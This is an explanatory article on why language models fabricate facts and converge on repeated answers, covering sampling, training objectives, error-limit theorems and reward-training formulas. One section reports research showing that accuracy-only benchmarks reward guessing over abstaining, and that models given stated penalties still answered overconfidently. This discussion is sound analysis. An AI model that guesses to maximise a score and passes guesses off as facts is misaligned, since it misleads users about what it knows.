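# Fabrication and convergence in language model outputs

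## What fabrication and convergence are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user types a question, the program builds an answer a few letters at a time, each time estimating what is likely to come next given everything before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

Language models tend to fabricate, which means stating details that nothing supports, such as a book nobody wrote or a ruling no court gave. They also tend to converge, which means giving much the same answer over and over to requests that have many good answers. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's researchers describe asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and getting three different titles, all wrong. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026),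 Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested convergence by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river.

The chatbot gave different answers when only one could be right, while the metaphors matched even though nothing required them to. A single answer can also show both tendencies, when a model invents the same detail each time.

### From a prompt to an answer

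A language model works with tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For any text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, that is, positive numbers that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

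The z(i) are the scores, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four tokens, each standing for a possible next action for a customer-service program: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 when T is 1.

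A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so under fixed conditions it gives the same answer every time. Chatbots more often sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy case, "look up the order" would come out about 64 times in 100. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the loop repeats until the answer ends. Each choice narrows what can follow. Once the text reads "The report's author was", almost every fluent continuation is a name, whether or not the model's training text ever linked a name to that report. Unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or a database, nothing in the loop checks a statement against an outside source.

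Temperature changes how evenly the probabilities are spread. At T = 0.5 the leading option in the toy case rises from 0.637 to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453, while the least likely option rises from 0.019 to 0.079. The ranking stays the same. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent method, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The paper also explains a drawback of high temperatures, which make unacceptable tokens more likely along with neglected good ones. Many systems therefore add top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach some total p, such as 0.9, and drops the rest.

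### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, which developers set by training. Training first produces a base model, whose only task is to predict text. The procedure runs the model on an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts the parameters to minimize −Σ log Q(next token | text so far), where Q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A small Q adds a large amount to this sum. A model that met this goal perfectly would produce common and rare phrasings in the same proportions as its training text. But the goal contains no term for truth. As OpenAI points out, the training text has no labels marking statements true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language.

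Post-training, which is all the training after the base model, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts by training the model to predict good replies to example questions. Preference training comes next. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes its classic form, in which people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers as they would, and the developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the scoring model and adjusts the main model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In further reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of these tasks, such as sums or coding problems, have answers that a program can check.

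Few companies publish the whole training sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report training the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom it to long documents. Post-training then used example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the larger of the two model sizes, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including several trial runs for each post-training step. Post-training matters more than its length suggests because it changes the goal. A base model does well by matching the variety of its text. Preference training and reinforcement learning reward answers that score highly, and a model may score very well by giving the same safe answer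 every time.

### What counts as fabrication

A fabrication is a specific detail that a model states as fact although neither its input nor the world supports it. The definition includes the input because people often give a model a document to work on. For example, a summary contains a fabrication if it adds a date found neither in the document nor in any record, even if the rest is faithful to the document.

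Published definitions tend to be wider. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, instead lists "confabulation" among the risks of generative AI. It uses the term for confidently stated false content, and also for outputs that stray from the prompt or contradict what the model said earlier. Both definitions include many errors that involve no invention.

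A model that multiplies two numbers wrongly, or repeats a popular misconception from its training text, has made an ordinary mistake, not a fabrication, because it hasn't made up a detail to fill a gap. The two are hard to tell apart from the output, since a wrong birth date looks the same whether the model invented it or copied it from a source with a typo. A model that guesses a birthday has, by OpenAI's calculation, a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A correct guess comes from the same process as a wrong one, but it doesn't count as fabrication because the definition depends on the result.

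Fabrication differs from lying because it doesn't require a speaker who says something they disbelieve in order to mislead. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) borrows a psychiatric phrase for the human counterpart, "honest lying", in which a person sincerely reports a false memory. Fabrication also differs from fiction written on request. If a model invents a lighthouse keeper for a story the user asked for, it isn't claiming that he exists, but including him in a local history would be fabrication.

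### Hallucination or confabulation

"Hallucination" is the most common label, but it is often criticised. In psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They propose "confabulation", the clinical term for giving incorrect narrative details without realising they are incorrect or intending to deceive, as happens in dementia and after brain injury, among other conditions. *Confabulation* (2024) reports two more arguments for the word: it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and it signals that there is no malice, whereas "fabrication" might suggest that there is.

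According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the analogy holds for behaviour, in that gaps are filled with a coherent account, but the mechanisms are fundamentally different because a language model has no memory of a life to misremember. The term "fabrication" has also been criticised. NIST records a complaint that both it and "hallucination" attribute human traits to software. Researchers do not seem greatly concerned. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which about 40% of respondents preferred "fabrication".

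A more practical problem with "confabulation" is that two papers use it in nearly opposite senses, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that persist under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tried, with the model never expressing doubt. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some variant produces the correct answer, which would include the sotorasib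 error. "Repeated error" is a safer name for a false answer that a model gives repeatedly to the same question.

Kim and colleagues also argue that confident errors should be separated from abstention, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Of the papers they audited, all with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought expressed uncertainty should be treated separately from confident errors, and 4 said their own work had done so. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things. A related property is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

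### What counts as convergence

Convergence is the tendency of outputs to resemble each other where many different answers would be acceptable. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish within-model convergence ("intra-model repetition"), which is similarity among one model's repeated answers, from between-model convergence ("inter-model homogeneity"), which is similarity among different models' answers. A writer who finds one chatbot repetitive can try another, but between-model convergence removes much of the benefit of switching.

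Sameness is a fault only for some requests. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds by which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. Some of their examples show the range:

| Request | Should stay the same | May usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | The answer | Nothing of substance |
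| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | That the answer is correct | Which country |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The number | The method |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The facts | Which factual perspective the answer takes |
| Tell me a riddle. | Very little | Theme, form, tone |

In a small study, 22 annotators judged whether pairs of answers differed, some using this scheme and some without it. The two groups mostly agreed, so the scheme seems close to ordinary intuition. A single request can also call for both consistency and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a question about managing severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should stay the same across answers, while the treatment options should range widely.

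Dhingra puts hallucination and homogenisation on one scale, where hallucination is too much variation in factual answers and homogenisation is too little variation in creative ones. This fits the three dissertation titles but fits repeated errors poorly, because a model can give the same false answer every time.

Research on variety often uses two measures, entropy and the effective number. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each different answer. It is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when the different answers are equally common. The effective number is the exponential of entropy, if entropy is computed with natural logarithms. A value of 3 means that the answers are as varied as three equally common ones would be. Farquhar and colleagues group answers by meaning before computing entropy, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

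Embedding similarity suits longer texts. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists, which is at most 1, measures how close the texts are. The result should be compared with the similarity expected without convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas.

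### An invented author

Suppose a user asks a model who wrote a report that does not exist. The model always answers with one of five invented names, A to E, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability that two independent answers match is 0.5² + 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.32. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares, which is also 0.32. The probability of A rises to 0.78, and the probability of a match roughly doubles.

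| Temperature | Name A | Name B | C, D and E, each | Chance that two answers match | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 4.7 |

(The sums treat each name as one token. Real names usually take several, with temperature acting on each, so actual figures would differ.)

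Reducing fabrication can leave convergence unchanged, and vice versa. Every answer in the table is false, so raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but no more accurate. If further training instead moved nine tenths of the probability to "I know of no such report" and left the names in their old proportions, fabrications would fall to one answer in ten, but two fabricated answers would still match 32% of the time.

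The example also shows why agreement is poor evidence of truth. At the low temperature, a user who asks twice to check the answer will see the same name nearly two times out of three, and may take the repetition as confirmation. Asking a second model may not help. If it draws on the same five names at temperature 1 but prefers B to A, with their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 swapped, the two models still agree 23% of the time. If it invents five other names, the models never agree.

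There are several kinds of evidence about fabrication and convergence. Mathematical proofs show what must happen under stated assumptions, as in a theorem on unavoidable error in base models. Tests of outputs show how often something happens, and tracing answers to training data or to a model's internal workings can help explain why. Researchers test remedies by changing one thing and observing the result. Studies of published text, and experiments with people who write with these models, examine what happens after a chatbot gives its answer.

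## Mathematical arguments for why models fabricate and converge

Researchers can work out mathematically what a model would write if it reached the goal that developers train it towards. Their conclusions apply to models of any size, provided the assumptions hold. The main result on fabrication is a lower limit on the errors of base models, and the main result on convergence is a formula for the best possible outcome of training on rewards.

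### Writing true statements and recognising them

OpenAI's researchers proved in 2025 that base models would make errors even if their training text contained no false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contains a revised version of the argument. Two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already proved a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for models that produce statements without a prompt and never abstain.

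Not every language model has to make errors. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything, or recites random passages from error-free text, never states a falsehood. But such programs are bad at predicting text, which is a base model's only purpose. A perfect copy of the distribution behind the training text would also make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem applies to models between these extremes, which fit a finite text well but imperfectly.

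The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test that tosses a coin for each item. On heads it draws a statement from the source of the training text, which is always valid. On tails it picks one of the plausible false statements, all equally likely. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is then:

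error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a false statement. The misclassification rate is the share of test items it labels wrongly. |V| is the number of plausible valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones, so |V|/|E| is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones.

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements whose individual probabilities are above the threshold and those statements' share of the source text. Prediction training pushes δ towards zero. If the total were too high, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment has no such difference left once it reaches a minimum of the loss.

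The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. A false statement above the threshold comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. The model can also mislabel valid statements by giving them too little probability. Suppose the valid statements below the threshold make up 30% of the source text. A calibrated model must then put about 30% of its probability below the threshold too. The valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|, so almost all the rest falls on false statements.

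Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and cannot abstain. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. That label is wrong only for the true date, which comes up in half the tests, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower limit on the error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.9973, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to four decimal places.

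### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how many facts a training text leaves out, even though nobody can list them all. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays it gives only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a one in five chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So if the same source produced one more statement, the chance that it would concern someone new is also about one in five. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

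The model can only guess the birthdays of those new people, and almost every guess is wrong. In OpenAI's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised all 200 of the one-off birthdays, but their number indicates how many other birthdays the text has missed.

The full theorem defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

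error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, if every question has the same number of wrong answers. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Errors at least | Errors a calibrated model can stay under |
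|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No limit | 24.1% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

For small collections, the correction terms are so large that the result is uninformative. For very large collections, the limits approach the singleton rate, so the 20% in the example is close to the best a calibrated model can do.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that this answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that questions come from the same mix as the training text. The researchers call this last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. But a different mix can either raise or lower the error rate. Users who ask mostly about celebrities should see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, and genealogists should see more.

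In the earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) restates it, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting a fact absent from the training text, but this result is uninformative once the text is large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Their proof also needed unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true. A model that could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, for example by inferring a person's approximate age from their career, would hallucinate less.

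The limit is also uninformative for some kinds of fact. Training texts mention almost every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Few book and article references should appear only once either, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

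Trigram models, an older type of language model that predicted each word from the previous two, are a simple example of how a poor model causes errors. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Counting letters is a modern example. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

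### Why a model can still abstain

A program that answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim, made by newspapers and some researchers, that hallucination is inevitable.

Such a program avoids the lower limit because its δ is large. Suppose that the training text always gives a date where someone asks for a birthday, but a model always outputs "I don't know". The model gives that reply a probability of 1, but the reply never appears in the text, so δ is 1 and the lower limit drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that has learnt not to fabricate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's published measurements show that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

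Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem for a base model. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact, so a model that copies them will abstain about as often as they do, largely regardless of which facts it has learnt. The theorem holds even when the training text contains many abstentions. Changing when a model abstains is left to post-training, and the proof does not rule out reducing errors to zero at that stage.

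### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Post-trained models still fabricate, and OpenAI blames the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and any guess with a chance above zero scores better on average than abstaining. The same is true for a model that can search the web when its search doesn't find the answer.

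The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A guess with probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) The table gives the average score for some other guesses.

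| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some national exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI's addition is to state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is secret, a model can't determine how confident it should be before answering, and how models that often abstain rank against models that rarely do will depend on the penalty chosen. With a stated penalty, one model could do best at every penalty level by changing how often it abstains. OpenAI also wants these penalties in the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the many tests that reward guessing.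 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing fabrications.

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a test-taker trying to maximize its score, so it explains why models fabricate only if benchmark scores shape how models are built. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because developers use these scores to choose their data, methods and models. That is plausible, and they give an example in which accuracy slightly favours the wrong model. On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained far more and made many fewer errors. The example shows that the score can mislead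 a developer, but not how much of today's fabrication comes from such choices. Training models with different scoring rules could help to answer that.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models respond to stated penalties. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, as the argument predicts, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right or they did not act on the penalty, and the scores alone don't show which.

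### Errors about known facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the explanation that a model may have the right fact and still follow a more familiar association. This differs from the explanation the birthday example might suggest, that models fabricate because they lack facts. In one example, they describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because his name appears so often with special relativity.

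The main test used descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a single added fact excluded one of them. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant facts. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate factual questions correctly.

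A second test had 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. These mistakes are failures of reasoning, not fabrications.

The results are compatible with the error limit, which is a minimum and covers facts absent from the training text. For a choice between one right and one wrong answer, the limit gives no information, because |V|/|E| is then 1 and cancels the other terms. The results do show that filling every gap in a model's knowledge would leave some errors. Hu and colleagues' theorem, that the model favors the more frequent association, explains less than their experiment. It assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The wide range of error rates suggests that some models do use the rest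 of the prompt.

### A trade-off between accuracy and range

A separate line of theory connects fabrication to lost variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) treats a language as a possibly infinite set of valid sentences that a learner has to work out from examples. OpenAI summarises this and related work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second failure is called mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of probable answers.

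Suppose every example a model has seen ends in an even number. The rule might be "even numbers only", or it might be "any number", with the odd ones not yet seen. A model that writes odd numbers risks breaking the first rule, while a model that avoids them misses half the valid outputs under the second. Valid examples alone may never show which rule is correct. Examples marked as invalid would help, but base models are trained without them.

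The result concerns what a learner can guarantee over an unlimited sequence of examples. It does not measure how much variety a real model loses, and a model with mode collapse in this sense could still produce millions of different sentences. Post-training more directly explains the narrow range of answers that users notice in chatbots.

### The formula for reward training

Training on rewards usually has two parts. The developer wants answers that score well, but also wants the model to stay close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage, so that it doesn't drift into high-scoring gibberish. The training therefore maximises

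average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability of an answer y under the new model and π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

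The best possible result is easy to derive. Moving a little probability onto answer y adds its reward R(y) to the average and costs β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum, no move from one answer to another brings a gain, so R(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be equal for all answers. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. So the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula.

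The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another and β is 0.05, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. Two answers that were equally common would then appear 88% and 12% of the time. The next table applies the same calculation to four equally common answers, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

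| β | Share of each answer, best to worst | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33%, 27%, 22%, 18% | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 86%, 12%, 2%, 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% for the best | 1.0 |

A reader might consider all four answers good and not even notice a difference of 0.1. The formula gives the same result regardless, even if the difference is an accident of the scoring model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly set β as low as 0.001. The same gap of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

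The formula also shows how different models can come to agree. Suppose one reference model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, while another gives A 40% and B 60%. Independent answers from the two match 48% of the time. If both are then trained with β at 0.05 and a reward that favours A by 0.1, the first gives A 92% of the time and the second 83%, and they match 78% of the time. Similar rewards would therefore be enough for between-model convergence, even if companies didn't copy each other's models. Rewards could be similar because the companies' raters had similar tastes, for example.

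### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the training goal itself leads to collapse. If the optimum is narrow, better training or more computing power only brings the model closer to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only works against. But *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero.

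The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. An answer with odds of one in 10⁴³ has a probability above zero, but no user will ever see it, so GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is more useful for describing convergence in practice.

Their title is too strong, though, for tasks where all correct answers earn the same reward. In mathematics and coding, a program often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factors for any two correct answers then cancel, leaving their relative shares unchanged. If the reference model used one correct method 15 times as often as another, so will the trained model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a collapse because they want all high-scoring answers to have a high probability. Training adds no variety among the correct answers here, but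 it doesn't remove any either. If real models lose variety among equally correct answers during this kind of training, the formula for the optimum cannot explain the loss, and the cause must be either how the training gets to the optimum or rewards that were not actually equal.

When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one the trained model favors. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 started out about 6.7 times as likely as another with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the higher-reward answer becomes the more likely one when β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation the order switched between 0.15 and 0.10. A weak penalty can therefore help a rare answer if its reward is higher, while a strong penalty preserves the variety of the reference model, including its bad answers.

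### A preference for the familiar

The formula works with any reward, so the effect on variety depends on what raters like. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling, argued that raters prefer familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that raters tended to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even among answers matched for correctness. They call this typicality bias.

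Suppose that the reward for an answer is its quality plus α × log π₀(y), where α measures the taste for familiar text. Among answers of equal quality, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

The reference model's probabilities are raised to a power above 1 and then rescaled. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the power is 3. An answer with twice the reference probability of another gains only 0.07 points from the preference for familiar text, but a 60/40 split becomes 77/23 and an 80/20 split becomes 98/2.

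A power of 3 corresponds to a temperature of one third, but here the change is built into the model, so users get it even at the normal temperature setting. It also acts on whole answers rather than on one token at a time, as temperature does.

A preference for familiar sentences can change which idea is most likely when one idea has more wordings than another. Suppose one idea has a single wording with probability 0.4, and a second idea has six wordings with probability 0.1 each. The second idea is more likely, at 60%. Raising each wording's probability to the power of 3 and rescaling so they sum to 1 gives the first idea 91%.

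More data from the same raters would not remove the bias, because the bias is a shared preference rather than random noise. The extra data would only measure that preference more precisely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats this loss of variety as a problem with the data as well as the algorithm.

The same power also applies to fabrications. In the earlier example of five invented authors, two independent answers matched 32% of the time. If raters can't tell that the names are false and prefer the more familiar ones, a power of 3 raises the match rate to 85%. Preference training could turn varied fabrications into repeated ones without making fabrication more common.

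Typicality is unlikely to explain all convergence. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an equal choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the odds in favour of that option were over a million to one. Raising the base model's probabilities to the power of 3 could produce such odds only if the base model already preferred the option by more than 100 to 1, and it would leave an even split unchanged. Variety also doesn't always fall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that outputs were sometimes more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

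### Training on the output of earlier models

Model outputs end up on the web, and developers collect web text to train new models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued that repeating this cycle makes models lose the rare parts of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this collapse does not happen if developers keep the real data and add the generated text to it.

A simple calculation shows how both can be right. It assumes that each model perfectly reproduces the shares of different answers in its training data. The first model learns from 100 real answers and generates 100 new ones. If these replace the real answers, the next model learns only from them, and each later model likewise learns only from the 100 answers generated by the one before. An answer with a share of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among the 100 new answers, and once it is gone, no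 later model can bring it back. Variety, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, falls on average to 99% of its previous value in each round. About 37% of the original variety is left after 100 rounds, and eventually only one answer remains.

Now suppose that each new batch of 100 joins a growing pool, which still includes the real answers. The second batch makes up half the pool, the third a third, and the hundredth only 1%, so each batch changes the shares less than the one before. On average, the round that brings the pool to k batches removes 1/(100 × k²) of the variety. These losses shrink fast enough that more than 99% of the variety survives, however many rounds follow, even though the real answers become a tiny fraction of the pool.

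The calculation assumes that nobody chooses among the generated answers, but in practice developers filter text for quality and people publish the outputs they like. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated this selection with simple statistical distributions, using a filter that favoured samples close to a limited reference set. In one simulation, the spread of the data started at about 2.0. It stayed near that level when data accumulated without a filter, fell to about 0.24 when data accumulated with the filter, and fell almost to zero when data was replaced with the filter in use. In another simulation, which mixed common and rare groups, the rarest group shrank under accumulation with the filter. Under replacement with the filter, it vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300.

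So the reply to Shumailov and colleagues holds for generated text that fairly represents the model's training data. If preference training has already narrowed a chatbot's text, that text is not representative, and each round pushes the pool further in the same direction, whereas the random losses in the calculation would have faded away. These simulations use numbers rather than language, and they do not estimate how fast such narrowing would happen on the web.

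### Predictions to test

The arguments lead to different predictions about which facts models invent and which answers they repeat. Some tests of these predictions require access to a base model, its training text or the training process, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

| Argument | What a test should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen once | In base models, errors on arbitrary facts rise with the singleton rate | Calibrated base models with errors well below the singleton rate |
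| Scoring rules | Models trained with penalties for errors abstain more when unsure | The same fabrication under either scoring rule |
| Familiar associations | Errors on facts that the model gets right when asked separately | Errors only where the model lacks the fact |
| Reward formula | Less variety as β falls, with equally rewarded answers keeping their relative shares | No effect of β on variety |
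| Typicality | Common answers gain most, even among answers of equal quality | Gains unrelated to how common an answer was |
| Training on model output | Large losses when generated text replaces real text, small ones when it is added without selection | Equal losses in both cases |

The typicality argument can be tested precisely. If preference training raises probabilities to a power, then it should multiply the log-odds between two equally good answers by the same factor for every such pair. A plot of the log-odds after training against those before it should then show a straight line through the origin with a slope above 1. A reward for some other quality, such as politeness or length, would raise or lower the probabilities of answers regardless of how common they were, which would scatter the points.

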